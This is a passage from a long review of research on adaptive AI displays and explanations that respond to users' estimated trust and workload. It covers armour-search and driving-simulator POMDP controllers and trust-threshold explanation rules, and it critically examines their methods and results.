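The model could be improved by making the probability that the user agrees with a recommendation depend on the display and on whether the recommendation is right, as well as on trust. This would require estimating twelve probabilities instead of the current two. The experimenters already have the data to do this, because they know which recommendations were wrong.

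Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, estimate the missing quantity directly. They call it the value of information, and for a case x it is

value of information(x) = expected loss without the information − expected loss with it

They prove that the best rule is to show the information only where this value is positive. If the system can show the information in only a limited share of cases, it should pick those with the highest values. Because no one judges the same case both with and without the information, they estimate the two losses from different people who judged the same cases. The result describes an average person and does not account for how much a particular user trusts the system.

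### The Q-MDP method

Solving a POMDP exactly requires planning over every belief the system might come to hold, and the computing time grows exponentially with the number of actions and observations. Akash and colleagues instead used an approximation called Q-MDP. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) credits the method to Littman and colleagues in 1995 and describes its central assumption, that all uncertainty about the state disappears after one step.

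Under that assumption, most of the work can happen before the mission starts:

1. Give each of the four states (low or high trust, with low or high workload) a value, which can be zero to begin with. The value stands for the total discounted reward the system can expect from that state onwards.
2. Take each state with each of the 12 combinations of recommendation, last experience and display. Average over the states that might follow, counting the immediate reward plus 0.9375 times the value of the next state. This produces 48 numbers, called Q-values.
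3. For each state and display, average the Q-values over the recommendation and the last experience, which the system can't control.
4. Make the best of the three averages the new value of the state. Return to step 2 and repeat until the values stop changing.

The third step requires the probability of each uncontrollable input. The robot recommends light and heavy armour equally often, and its previous recommendation was wrong 30% of the time. A light-armour recommendation therefore gets a weight of 0.15 after a mistake and 0.35 after a correct recommendation, and a heavy-armour recommendation gets the same weights. Without this step, the system would treat the recommendation and the robot's past accuracy as things it could choose, and would plan as if the robot's previous recommendation were always correct.

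During the mission, the system looks up the Q-values based on the current recommendation and whether the last one was correct. For each display, it multiplies each Q-value by the probability it currently assigns to the corresponding state and adds the results. It then shows the display with the highest total.

A simplified case shows how ζ affects the choice. Suppose the robot has recommended light armour and only the current building matters. After the bare report, the user has a 90% chance of high trust and a 50% chance of high workload. After the images, the chances are 70% for high trust and 80% for high workload. These percentages are invented, but the costs come from the model.

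| | Decision cost | Response time | Weighted cost, ζ = 0.50 | Weighted cost, ζ = 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare report | 8.76 s | 1.84 s | 5.30 | 8.14 |
| Thermal images | 8.37 s | 2.52 s | 5.44 | 7.84 |

The controller would show the bare report at ζ = 0.50 and the images at ζ = 0.91. In this example, it would switch from one to the other at about ζ = 0.64.

The planning differs slightly from the mission. Step 4 picks one display for each state after averaging over the recommendations, but during the mission the system picks a display after seeing the recommendation. Suppose one display loses 4 seconds with light armour and 6 with heavy, and another does the reverse. The average loss used in planning is 5 seconds for either display, but the system will lose only 4 by switching between them. This mismatch matters only if the plan undervalues some states more than others.

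A better-known weakness of Q-MDP is that it assumes the state will be known after the next step, so it places no value on gathering information about it. A Q-MDP controller would therefore never choose a display just to learn whether the user trusts the robot. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and Särkkä, 2025) states that with this approximation "information gathering becomes incidental, rather than intentional". *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) notes that such methods work well when the actions that provide useful information are also rewarding in themselves.

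This weakness probably does little harm in the armour mission. In the fitted model, one choice by the user shows almost with certainty whether trust is high or low, so the assumption that trust will soon be visible is almost true. Response time is a less clear sign of workload, but in the model no display makes workload easier to infer than any other. The weakness would matter more with the hospital robots, where users with low trust still relied on the robot about half the time.

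### When the controller shows more

At ζ = 0.50, the controller never uses the thermal images, because the response-time penalty is too large. It chooses between the bare report and the sensor bar:

| Robot recommends | Last recommendation | Display |
|---|---|---|
| Light armour | Wrong | Sensor bar if trust and workload are both probably high, otherwise the bare report |
| Light armour | Right | The same, but the bar appears at a lower probability of high trust |
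| Heavy armour | Wrong | Sensor bar |
| Heavy armour | Right | Bare report if trust is probably high and workload low, otherwise the sensor bar |

Akash and colleagues attribute the pattern to risk. Following a recommendation of light armour can lead to an injury, so the controller acts to prevent too much trust, especially when the robot has just been right. When the robot recommends heavy armour, a user who complies loses at most 4 seconds, so the controller always acts to raise trust. The controller also shows the sensor bar when workload is high because, in the fitted model, that display is the most likely to reduce workload.

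The penalties in the reward formula lead to the same behaviour. The controller discourages trust in one recommendation and encourages it in the other, and both actions push the user towards heavy armour.

At 0.91 and 0.95, the controller shows the thermal images when the probability of high trust is very high, to stop the user from following the robot blindly. It uses them more at 0.95 than at 0.91.

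The model's estimate of trust can easily reach "very high" because it mostly reflects the user's last choice. The images therefore tend to appear after the user agrees with the robot and disappear after the user disagrees. For example, a searcher who sees a gunman in the images and rightly rejects the robot's advice is likely to get a report without images at the next building. This probably explains some of the rapid switching that Akash and colleagues observed.

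### The two validation studies

Akash and colleagues tested the controllers in two online experiments with the same mission. Each participant completed three missions in random order, each with a different method for choosing the display.

- The first study compared fixed high transparency with the controllers at ζ = 0.50 and 0.95. Of 120 participants, the analysis kept 100.
- The second compared fixed medium transparency, fixed high transparency and the controller at ζ = 0.91. It kept 97 of 104.

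The experimenters again excluded very slow responders. They analysed the remaining results together with those of the 196 people whose data had trained the model, adding up the decision rewards and the response times for each mission.

The decision rewards in this analysis came from the armour people actually chose and the buildings they entered, so the flaw in the formula couldn't distort the controllers' scores, though it could lead the controllers to choose poor displays.

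Among the fixed displays, the thermal images led to the best decisions, followed by the sensor bar and then the bare report. People responded more slowly with the images than with the other two. All three controllers fell between the bare report and the images on both measures. The higher ζ was, the more a controller's results resembled those of the images. With ζ at 0.91, people made better decisions than with the sensor bar but took longer.

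The controllers therefore worked as intended in one respect, because changing a single number moved the results along the trade-off between decision quality and speed. A designer could adjust that number to reach compromises that none of the three fixed displays offers.

No controller beat every fixed display on both measures. Always showing the images led to better decisions than using a controller, while always showing the bare report led to faster responses. Whether a controller is the best choice for a designer who cares about both depends on how much weight they give search time relative to response time. For participants trying to finish quickly, the natural score is the sum of the two times, but Akash and colleagues analysed them separately.

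The statistical tests also leave some doubt about whether the controllers did better than the sensor bar, because they show only that the way of choosing the display affected both measures overall. No one in the two validation studies had a mission with the bare report throughout, so every comparison with it relies on people from the earlier experiment.

### Whether a random mix would do as well

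A controller that scores between two fixed displays has not achieved much, because choosing between the displays at random would also do that. Suppose, with invented figures, that people lose 120 seconds to searching and injuries and 20 to responding when they see only the report, and 90 and 50 when they also see the images. Showing the images at a random half of the buildings should then lose them about 105 and 35 seconds, which is between the fixed displays on both measures. A controller that also scored 105 and 35 would have gained nothing from estimating trust and workload. If it scored 105 and 25, using the estimates would have saved 10 seconds of response time.

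The 2020 studies did not compare their controllers with a random mix of displays. A fair test would compare each controller with a mission that used each display as often as the controller did, but in random order.

The 2019 experiment by Akash and colleagues came closer. They had 81 people complete the earlier version of the mission three times. The experimenters picked the transparency level at random in the first mission, and a controller picked it in the other two. One controller's reward penalised only low trust and high workload, by 1 point each. The other's also penalised wearing protective gear needlessly, by 25 points, and going into danger without it, by 250.

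These rewards led the two controllers to behave in nearly opposite ways when the robot reported no danger. The first favoured high transparency for users who probably distrusted the robot, to gain their trust, though less so when workload was high. The second gave more information to users who probably trusted the robot, so that they would check its report.

With either controller, people responded faster, suffered fewer injuries and finished sooner than in the random mission. But the random mission always came first, so practice alone could have produced all three improvements. The paper also doesn't make clear whether the transparency level in the random mission changed from building to building or stayed the same for each person, so the baseline may not have been a mix of levels.

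The comparison between the two controllers is sounder because their order varied. People responded faster with the first and had fewer injuries with the second. The first controller did not raise agreement with the robot, even though raising trust was half of its purpose.

The number of correct decisions was about the same in all three missions. If injuries fell but correct decisions didn't rise, people must have made the opposite mistake more often, wearing the gear where there was no danger. They seem to have become more cautious, not better at spotting the robot's errors, and a reward formula that leaves out discrimination would encourage that caution.

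Another missing comparison is with a rule that ignores the user and shows the images only when the robot recommends light armour. By the earlier calculation, the images can be worth reading then, but not when the robot recommends heavy armour. This rule would halve the reading without estimating trust or workload, and there is little reason to use a controller that can't outperform it.

### Evidence that a learned choice can beat chance

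Two other projects did compare their methods with random choice. Giacchetta and colleagues used 1,000 emails that people had classified as legitimate or fraudulent, some with an AI's prediction and some without. Showing the prediction every time lowered accuracy from about 79% to 76%. Their learned rule, limited to showing the prediction for at most 30% of emails, reached about 81%. It did better than random choice at every limit they tried.

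It also did better than showing the prediction for the most uncertain emails, a rule that never improved on showing no predictions. Giacchetta and colleagues point out that uncertainty measures how hard a case is, and help may not be useful on a hard case. The same objection applies to a controller that adds information whenever the user seems to be struggling.

The email test replayed answers that people had already given, whereas Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tested a learned policy on new people in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Participants chose between two exercise plans for fictional characters. For each question, the policy gave them no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or help on request. Buçinca and colleagues learned the policy from the answers of 142 people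 and tested it in a second experiment with 964, alongside two fixed kinds of help and a policy that picked at random for each question.

The policy trained to maximise accuracy beat all three alternatives, both among people who enjoy effortful thinking and among those who enjoy it less. With this policy, people who enjoy it less were right 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the AI alone. None of the policies trained to help people learn about exercise helped them learn more than the alternatives did.

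This is the kind of result the armour controllers lack, but it doesn't show that estimates of trust and workload are useful, since the policy used neither. The policy also tended to give no help on questions where the AI was wrong, and a recommendation with an explanation where the AI was right. That advantage is hard to reproduce, because a system in ordinary use has only its own confidence to go by and can't separate right answers from wrong ones as cleanly.

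Buçinca and colleagues also varied the kind of help within each session, so their policy was trained on data from people who were used to the help changing. The armour model was trained only on data from fixed displays, and Akash and colleagues suggest retraining it on data in which the display changes. Missions in which the display varies at random from building to building would provide those data, as well as the random mix that the controllers have yet to outperform.

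## Driving automation that acts unless the driver intervenes

A car keeps moving while its driver decides whether to take over, whereas in the armour mission nothing happens until the searcher chooses. At 50 km/h the car covers about 14 metres a second, so a driver who brakes a second late may stop past the line instead of well short of it. The driver also gets no recommendation, so has to notice the problem unprompted.

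The car therefore has to estimate the driver's trust mostly from a lack of intervention, which can also result from inattention. *Bimodal Trust*, a driving simulator study, notes that long experience with reliable automation may lead drivers to over-rely on it and respond poorly to its errors.

In their driving study, Akash and colleagues designed an adaptive display for a car with Level 2 automation, which steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. They point out that most people who supervise cars will be novices, unlike the trained professionals who supervise aircraft autopilots. Their controller shows or hides one set of graphics based on its estimates of the driver's trust and workload.

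### The simulator drives

Sixteen people aged 18 to 30 sat in a car cab in front of a projected city. Each took eight drives of four or five minutes, with three test intersections per drive. The drives covered every combination of light or heavy traffic, pedestrians present or absent, and graphics on or off. The graphics were augmented-reality boxes that appeared to sit in the scene, red around every visible car and blue around every visible pedestrian.

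The simulator imitated automated driving by replaying a researcher's earlier drive, and participants could take over by braking or steering. When they released the brake, the automated driving resumed. Eye-tracking glasses recorded where participants looked, but the recordings from six people were incomplete or too poor to use. That left ten people and 240 crossings of an intersection.

Akash and colleagues defined the car's reliability as high if it stopped more than 15 metres before the line, medium if it stopped between 5 and 15 metres before it, and low if it stopped closer than that or crossed the line. This measures how cautiously the car drove rather than how often it made a mistake, and they compare it to aggressiveness. The experimenters didn't balance stopping distance across the drives. Even if the crossings divided evenly, there would be only 40 for each pairing of display and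 reliability level.

The boxes gave drivers little help in judging the stops. Every visible pedestrian had one, which reassured drivers about what the car had detected, but the car's faults were in where it stopped.

### Letting trust and workload affect each other

The armour model treated trust and workload as separate. In the driving model, each depends on the previous state of both:

P(next trust and next workload) = P(next trust | trust, workload, conditions) × P(next workload | trust, workload, conditions)

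The conditions are the display, the car's reliability and the scene. The model updates 25 times a second, once for each frame of the eye-tracking video.

Small effects add up quickly at that rate. Suppose, with invented figures, that a driver with high trust has a 99% chance of still having high trust in the next frame when workload is low, and a 98% chance when workload is high. The chance of high trust lasting a full second is 78% with low workload and 60% with high workload. A display that raises workload can therefore reduce trust a moment later, even if it has no direct effect on trust.

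If every condition could affect both trust and workload, the model would need 192 transition probabilities, which is a lot to estimate from ten people. Akash and colleagues used cross-validation to look for a simpler version. They fitted each candidate to two-thirds of the crossings, checked how well it predicted the rest, and repeated this with 24 divisions of the data. They chose the candidate that scored best after a penalty for extra parameters.

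In the chosen model, reliability and the boxes affect both trust and workload, the presence of pedestrians affects only workload, and traffic density affects neither. These restrictions cut the number of transition probabilities to 72. The model also predicted the held-out crossings best.

Every split put crossings from the same ten drivers in both the training and the test data, so the result doesn't show how well the model would predict a new driver. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, recommends testing on participants and ways of interacting with the driver that were left out of the training data. For this controller, that would mean testing the model on drives in which the boxes appear and disappear.

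### What the model counts as trust and workload

In the fitted model, every driver starts with high trust. Drivers with low trust always take over, and drivers with high trust almost never do. The trust state therefore indicates little more than whether the driver is in control at that moment.

This is a problem in the case that motivated the design. In the model, workload affects where drivers look but has no direct effect on whether they take over. If an overloaded driver means to brake but hasn't yet done so, the model will record high trust. Akash and colleagues acknowledge earlier research showing that trust and reliance are less closely related under high workload. They assume that the model's link between trust and workload can account for this, but that link can only change the driver's estimated trust, so it can't represent a driver who distrusts the car and is slow to act.

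For workload, the model uses five gaze targets: the road, vehicles, pedestrians, the pavement and everything else, such as buildings or the car's interior. The fitting found two patterns of looking. Akash and colleagues called the more scattered one "high workload", using entropy as the measure of scatter:

entropy = −Σ p × log p

Here p is the share of time the driver spends looking at each target. With entropy calculated using natural logarithms, a driver who looks at the road 80% of the time and at vehicles 20% of the time has an entropy of 0.50, while one who divides the time equally among all five targets has an entropy of 1.61. Drivers looked mostly at the road and vehicles in the low-workload state, and more at pedestrians, the pavement and other things in the high-workload state.

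Akash and colleagues reason that more surveillance means more mental load, but a driver who looks around at a busy crossing may just be supervising well. In the model, pedestrians increased workload, partly because of how workload is defined, since drivers can look at pedestrians only when there are some. Similarly, if a blue box draws the driver's eye to a pedestrian, the workload estimate can rise even if the box makes the pedestrian easier to notice.

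Feng illustrates the general difficulty with a car that asks its driver to look at roadworks. A driver who then glances at them may understand the scene, or may only be doing as the car asked. A system that changes the display has to allow for its own effect on the driver's gaze.

Researchers also disagree about what gaze indicates. *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation* (Jeevanandam and Jain, 2026) lists earlier models of drivers and operators, including one that uses eye tracking to estimate trust and another that uses gaze and pupil size to estimate workload.

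### A reward for calibrated trust

The armour controllers' reward counted the seconds lost to searches, injuries and slow decisions. The driving controller's reward depends only on whether trust matches the car's reliability:

| | Low reliability | Medium reliability | High reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low trust | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| High trust | −1 | 0 | +1 |

With this reward, the designer doesn't have to decide how many seconds of delay are as bad as a collision, but the table weights the two kinds of mismatch equally. Because the trust state closely follows take-overs, half a second of failing to brake at a bad stop counts as much as half a second of needless braking at a good one. On a real road, failing to brake could injure someone, while needless braking would usually only cause a delay.

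The reward also has no penalty for high workload, so workload matters only through its effect on trust. The controller discounts future rewards so steeply that a reward one second away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one, and a reward three seconds away about 5%. The benefit of building up well-calibrated trust over a journey therefore has almost no effect on the controller's choices.

A controller that uses this table also has to predict how reliable the car is about to be. In the simulator, that means predicting where the car will stop. But a car that could predict it would cross the line could brake earlier. The table would be more useful for faults that a car can predict but not fix, such as a camera that works poorly in fog.

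### When the controller shows the boxes

Akash and colleagues calculated the policy with Q-MDP, the approximation they also used for the armour mission. It gives these rules:

| Reliability | No pedestrians | Pedestrians present |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Boxes on | Boxes on |
| Medium | On only if trust and workload are both low | Sometimes on at high workload too |
| High | On only if workload is low | Sometimes on at high workload too |

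The choice depends on workload even though the reward doesn't include it, because workload in the model affects trust. Akash and colleagues suggest that drivers may see pedestrians as a greater risk and trust the car less if the boxes are missing, which would explain why the boxes sometimes stay on at high workload.

The controller shows the boxes when reliability is low, which is harder to explain. In the fitted model, the boxes kept trust high even when the car stopped too close to the line. The reward deducts a point for high trust in that situation, so one would expect the controller to hide them. Akash and colleagues say showing them lets the driver make an informed decision, but the reward has no term for informed decisions.

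The planning method may be part of the reason. It treats the three reliability levels as equally likely, and the average reward across them is zero for both high trust and low trust. Neither trust level therefore offers much long-run advantage, and small differences in the fitted probabilities can decide whether the boxes appear.

It is also unclear whether the persistent trust was justified. In this model, high trust at low reliability means drivers did not take over when the car stopped badly. They may have seen from the boxes that the car had detected everyone, and correctly judged they didn't need to brake. Or the boxes may have made them feel safe with a car that was driving too aggressively, which would be over-trust.

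To tell these explanations apart, the experimenters would need to know at which crossings the driver should have taken over. *Predicting Trust Dynamics with Dynamic SEM in Human-AI Cooperation* (2024) used a standard of this kind for when to intervene, with 49 people who watched road footage presented as the view from an automated car. It counted a participant as over-trusting if they didn't intervene in a scene where the AI performed worse than a human would.

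Trust fell over time at the medium-reliability crossings, although the car stopped further from the line there than at the low-reliability ones. Akash and colleagues suggest that drivers were unsure what to make of a stop that was neither close to the line nor far from it. Something else about those crossings could also have affected how often people braked.

Neither of the controller's options shows the driver that the car is unreliable, but other displays can. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (Colley, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2013 experiment by Helldin and colleagues that used bars to show the car's uncertainty. Drivers who saw the bars trusted the car less and took control sooner. When the car is about to stop badly, such a display would be more suitable than one that reassures the driver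 by drawing a box around every pedestrian.

### Tests with drivers

Akash and colleagues left testing their controller with drivers to later work. Their policy is therefore a prediction from a model of ten people, none of whom saw the boxes switch on or off in response to their own behaviour.

In the closest completed test, *Context-Adaptive Management of Drivers' Trust in Automated Vehicles* (Azevedo-Sa et al., 2020) adapted what the car communicated to the driver. The study used Level 3 automation, in which the driver can do something else but may have to resume control. The system identified when a driver trusted the car too little or too much, and changed its communication style to encourage or warn them. Trust rose among under-trusting drivers and fell among over-trusting ones, and periods of miscalibrated trust became about 40% shorter. A completed test like this is better evidence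 for adapting to trust than a calculated policy. But a warning can lower a driver's trust without helping them see what is wrong on the road, and time spent with calibrated trust doesn't measure how quickly or safely drivers take over.

Other projects have tested only part of the loop, or adapted something else:

- *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) compared routes chosen with trust in mind against the shortest routes, using 21 drivers in a simulator. Drivers reported changes in their trust with buttons on the steering wheel, so the experimenters did not have to infer it from take-overs.
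- *Adaptive Driving Assistant Model (ADAM) for Advising Drivers of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) used data from nine young men driving a real Tesla. Its models predicted trust from vehicle data with 80% accuracy and chose spoken advice, but the 80% measures the prediction, not any benefit to drivers.

Colley and colleagues changed a car's display in response to its users, but between sessions rather than moment to moment. In their online study, 74 people rode in a simulated self-driving car. For some of them, an algorithm adjusted 16 settings, such as whether to show the car's planned path and how large to draw it. The algorithm used people's own ratings to look for a display that increased trust and perceived safety and reduced mental load.

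After the first day, some participants kept the same display, while the algorithm continued to adjust the others' displays once a day. In the adjusted group, mental load fell from 7.3 to 4.4 on a 20-point scale over three days, and average trust rose from 4.3 to 4.7 out of 5. The fall in load differed significantly from the trend in the group with fixed displays, but the rise in trust did not. The algorithm was designed to increase trust regardless of how well the car drove, so a display that caused over-trust would score as an improvement. Colley and colleagues did not measure take-overs or safety, and they acknowledge that the optimised displays could affect how people monitor the car.

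More recent work from Jain's laboratory has focused on estimating the driver's state. Jeevanandam and Jain had 20 people drive a simulated Level 3 car past construction zones. Drivers rated their trust, workload and perceived risk when they stopped at lights or stop signs. Between ratings, the system updated its estimates every second based on whether the automation was switched on. It fitted a separate model to each driver and identified which of the three states affected that driver's reliance. This addresses two weaknesses of the 2020 driving model, which had no state for perceived risk and assumed that all drivers respond alike.

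The system expresses each estimate as a range. For 11 drivers, the ranges were consistent with at least three-quarters of their later ratings, though some ranges were so wide that this was easy. The estimates also helped predict whether a driver would be using the automation a minute later. Given one moment when a driver was using it and another when they were not, the predictions ranked the two moments correctly 82% of the time on average, compared with 68% for a model that did not update during the drive.

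The automation in this experiment never failed, and the experimenters varied only road difficulty. The results therefore don't show whether the estimates would stay accurate when the car makes mistakes or changes its display. Jeevanandam and Jain list using the estimator in an adaptive system as future work.

Such a test is possible with other kinds of action automation. *When To Seek Help* (2024) fitted a POMDP to people supervising a robot that could work alone or ask for assistance. Under the resulting policy, the robot asked for help in difficult trials unless the probability of high trust exceeded about 73%. A second experiment compared this policy with one that ignored trust. For a car, the equivalent test would compare the adaptive boxes with a rule that depends only on the road, such as showing the boxes whenever pedestrians are present.

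The comparison would also need to randomise when the display changes. Feng warns that prompts can appear to help only because the system issued them in easier situations or to more responsive drivers. Feng recommends recording the system's decisions to show nothing, and measuring whether drivers understood the scene and controlled the car well after taking over.

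## Changing the explanation when reported trust is low or high

A system can adapt to trust without a POMDP by asking users how much they trust it and changing the explanation when the answer is very low or very high. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested this kind of threshold rule on science questions and medical diagnoses.

Each participant worked through 30 problems. For each one, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and then made a final choice. After each final choice, they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. If the rating was below 5, the AI's next answer came with a supporting explanation, three or four sentences arguing for it. If the rating was above 8, the next answer came with a counter-explanation, which still supported the answer but gave one or two reasons it might be wrong. If the rating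 was from 5 to 8, participants saw only the answer and the confidence.

One question was which property of water makes it a good solvent for salts. The supporting explanation described how polar water molecules pull the ions in a salt apart. The counter-explanation also gave polarity as the main reason, but added that low pH could help some salts dissolve.

### Trust and the next decision

The science questions had two options, and participants, who all had at least an undergraduate degree, got 67% right without help. Medical doctors recruited online did the diagnosis task. They chose among four conditions for each synthetic patient and were right 74% of the time. The experimenters simulated the AI, which let them control its accuracy. One version gave accurate confidence estimates and was right 71% of the time. A second version, used only for science questions, gave confidence estimates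 that were too high and was right 64% of the time.

Before testing any explanations, Srinivasan and Thomason checked whether trust affected reliance on the AI. They studied 30 people for each version of the science task and 20 doctors, and looked only at problems where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher. The correlation between trust ratings and how often people switched to the AI's answer ranged from 0.80 to 0.95 across the three groups.

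Those correlations use averages for each trust rating, which makes the link look stronger than it is for single decisions. They also mix differences between people with changes in the same person. Someone who likes AI may report a trust of 9 throughout and accept most advice, but changes in trust can't explain those choices. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found that a person's rate of over-reliance stayed stable during a session, although personality measures could not reliably predict it. If trust ratings mostly separate trusting people from sceptical ones, a system could classify each user early in the session instead of asking for a rating after every problem.

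Srinivasan and Thomason call extreme trust a cognitive bias that leads to worse decisions. But as trust rose, people accepted more of the AI's wrong advice and rejected less of its right advice. Whether someone with a trust of 9 decides worse than someone with a trust of 6 depends on which change is larger and how often the AI is right.

### Effects of the explanations

The next two experiments each compared three groups. One group never saw explanations, one saw them with every piece of advice, and one saw them only when trust passed the threshold. Each group had 30 people for each version of the science task and 20 for the diagnosis task. GPT-4o wrote the explanations in advance.

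Compared with no explanations, the threshold rule had these effects at the moments when it applied:

| | Supporting explanation, trust below 5 | Counter-explanation, trust above 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Error it was meant to reduce | Under-reliance fell 13–31% | Over-reliance fell 10–23% |
| Total inappropriate reliance | Fell 9–38% | Fell 19–36% |
| Accuracy of final decisions | Rose 10–19% | Rose 8–20% |

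Most of the improvements from supporting explanations and all of those from counter-explanations were statistically significant. Supporting explanations helped most with the overconfident AI, which also produced the most moments of low trust.

Total inappropriate reliance is the share of right advice that people reject plus the share of wrong advice that they accept. If an explanation raises acceptance of both right and wrong advice by 10 percentage points, the first share falls by 10 points, the second rises by 10, and the total stays the same. A lower total therefore means people became better at telling right advice from wrong. The explanations in the used-car experiment did not improve this ability.

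The accuracy gains also look too large to come from persuasion alone. If people and the AI make mistakes independently, science participants would disagree with the accurate version on about 43% of problems (0.71 × 0.33 + 0.29 × 0.67), and the AI would be right in about 55% of those disagreements. Persuading people to accept its advice 10 percentage points more often, whether the advice is right or wrong, would then raise their accuracy on the disagreements by only 1 point.

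For the same reason, the percentages in the table overstate the benefit over a whole session. They cover only disagreements that happened at extreme levels of trust. If a third of the disagreements happened at those levels, a 15-point gain there would add about 2 points to accuracy over all 30 problems.

A third experiment, with the accurate AI, gave some people supporting explanations when their trust was low and counter-explanations when it was high, in the same session. On both tasks, they made more accurate decisions than people who got only one kind of explanation or neither. Each kind helped about as much as it had when used alone.

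### Why constant explanations did worse

The doctors were less accurate when every piece of advice came with a supporting explanation than when none did. On science questions with the accurate AI, constant supporting explanations led people with low trust to reject more of its correct advice. Constant counter-explanations helped less than occasional ones. With the overconfident AI, people with high trust who saw constant counter-explanations did worse than those who saw no explanations.

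Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that constant supporting explanations exposed people to so many misleading arguments that they stopped trusting the explanations. The researchers had instructed GPT-4o to write a convincing case for an option even if it did not believe that option was correct. With an AI that is right 71% of the time, someone who saw every explanation would read about nine persuasive arguments for wrong answers in 30 problems, and would learn each time that the argument had been wrong. Someone who saw supporting explanations only during a brief dip in trust might read one such argument.

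Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people look less closely at counter-explanations when these warnings always appear. A third reason is that users whose trust is not low may rely too much on constant supporting explanations. On two of the three tasks, these explanations helped at low trust but not when all disagreements were counted, which Srinivasan and Thomason read as a sign of this overreliance.

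The procedure may also have contributed. Whenever a supporting explanation appeared, people had to wait 15 seconds before making their final choice. Over 30 problems, that adds up to seven and a half minutes in a task that typically took about 15. Boredom or irritation could have made these participants less careful.

Always showing an explanation can work well on other tasks. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answering questions from a law school admission test were right 72.5% of the time with explanations from a language model, compared with 48.5% when they saw only the AI's answer. They also recovered from wrong AI answers more often. Explanations written by experts raised accuracy to only 55.5%, so the benefit depended heavily on the explanation. Adapting explanations to trust adds less when a good explanation helps nearly everyone.

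### Pauses without explanations

Doctors and pilots have long used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt quick judgements, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). In their fourth experiment, Srinivasan and Thomason tested whether a delay alone would help people answering science questions with the accurate AI.

When trust was above 8, the system showed people the advice, asked them to consider it carefully, and made them wait 10 seconds before choosing. This pause reduced inappropriate reliance and improved accuracy. When trust was below 5, the system showed the message "The AI is thinking..." for 10 seconds before the advice. This message was untrue because the AI did no extra reasoning. It had little effect on inappropriate reliance and did not improve accuracy.

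People in the chatbot study by Cox and colleagues did take thinking time as a sign of effort, and they described more trust in a chatbot whose displayed thinking stressed expertise. But those displays had content, and nobody marked the chatbot's advice right or wrong. The science participants had already seen the AI make mistakes, and a message without such content gave them no reason to expect a better answer.

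Because the pause helped, it is harder to tell how much the explanations themselves did. The 15-second wait with the supporting explanations may have helped people by giving them time to reconsider. The thinking message does not rule this out, because it delayed people before the advice, when they had nothing new to consider. A proper control would give people with low trust a 15-second pause after the advice, without an explanation. Srinivasan and Thomason describe the compulsory wait only for supporting explanations, so it is unclear whether it also affected the counter-explanations.

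### The test with LLaMA-3.1

The fifth experiment replaced the simulated AI with a real language model, the small LLaMA-3.1-8B. For each science question, the model generated ten lines of reasoning, each ending in an answer. The most common answer became its advice, and the share of the ten that reached that answer became its confidence. When people reported low trust, they also saw a line of reasoning that led to the advice. When they reported high trust, they saw one that led to the other answer, if any of the ten did.

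Thirty people used this version and 30 used the model without explanations. The results again cover moments of extreme trust:

| | No explanations | Threshold rule |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, trust below 5 or above 8 | 58.4% | 67.8% |
| Total inappropriate reliance, trust below 5 or above 8 | 83.5% | 68.2% |
| Under-reliance, trust below 5 | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Over-reliance, trust above 8 | 56.4% | 42.4% |

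People accepted a larger share of right advice than of wrong advice, and this gap roughly doubled, from 16.5 to 31.8 percentage points. Srinivasan and Thomason report no significance test for this experiment, and no group saw explanations every time.

These counter-explanations also differed from earlier ones, which only raised doubts about the AI's answer. They argued for the other option, and each question had only two, so whenever the advice was wrong they argued for the correct answer. They also appeared only when at least one of the ten lines of reasoning disagreed with the advice, so seeing one was a hint that the model might be mistaken.

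### Other explanations for the gains

The experimenters randomly assigned people to groups, but not to levels of trust. The low-trust comparison includes only people who reported low trust, and the explanations could affect who did. Suppose each group has five stubborn sceptics and five waverers, all starting with a trust of 4. If supporting explanations raise the waverers' trust to 6, later low-trust moments in that group come only from the sceptics, while those in the group without explanations still come from all ten people. The comparison then makes the explanations look worse than they are. If explanations that turn out to be wrong instead lower careful people's trust below 5, the bias could go the other way.

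Comparing all the disagreements largely avoids this problem. In that comparison, the threshold rule also did better than no explanations in almost every case, but usually by a smaller margin. Srinivasan and Thomason did not test those differences for significance.

Each result also comes from a small number of people. Someone whose trust is always low contributes many decisions to the low-trust results, while most others contribute few or none. When Srinivasan and Thomason instead averaged over people, counting only those with at least three relevant decisions, the trends were similar. But most groups then had fewer than ten people for under-reliance or over-reliance at extreme trust, and fewer than five for the total.

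The advantage over constant explanations could also come from showing fewer of them. At low trust, both groups saw the same kind of explanation, so any difference between them must come from what had happened earlier or from which people were compared. If people pay more attention to an explanation they rarely see, showing explanations at random moments might work as well. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) includes a random-timing control in a study of when a language model should offer help. It keeps the help the same and compares timing that follows the user's needs, timing that deliberately goes against them, and random timing.

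A comparison with a fixed two-sided explanation is also missing. Supporting explanations helped users with low trust and counter-explanations helped users with high trust, so showing everyone both might help each group without the system having to measure trust. In the small exam-problem experiment by Palod and colleagues, two-sided explanations made people more accurate than showing only the answer did.

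### High trust that the AI has earned

The threshold rule depends on how much people trust the AI, regardless of whether that trust is warranted. A rating of 9 is probably too high for an AI that is right 71% of the time but may be appropriate for one that rarely errs. The rule would show a counter-explanation in both cases.

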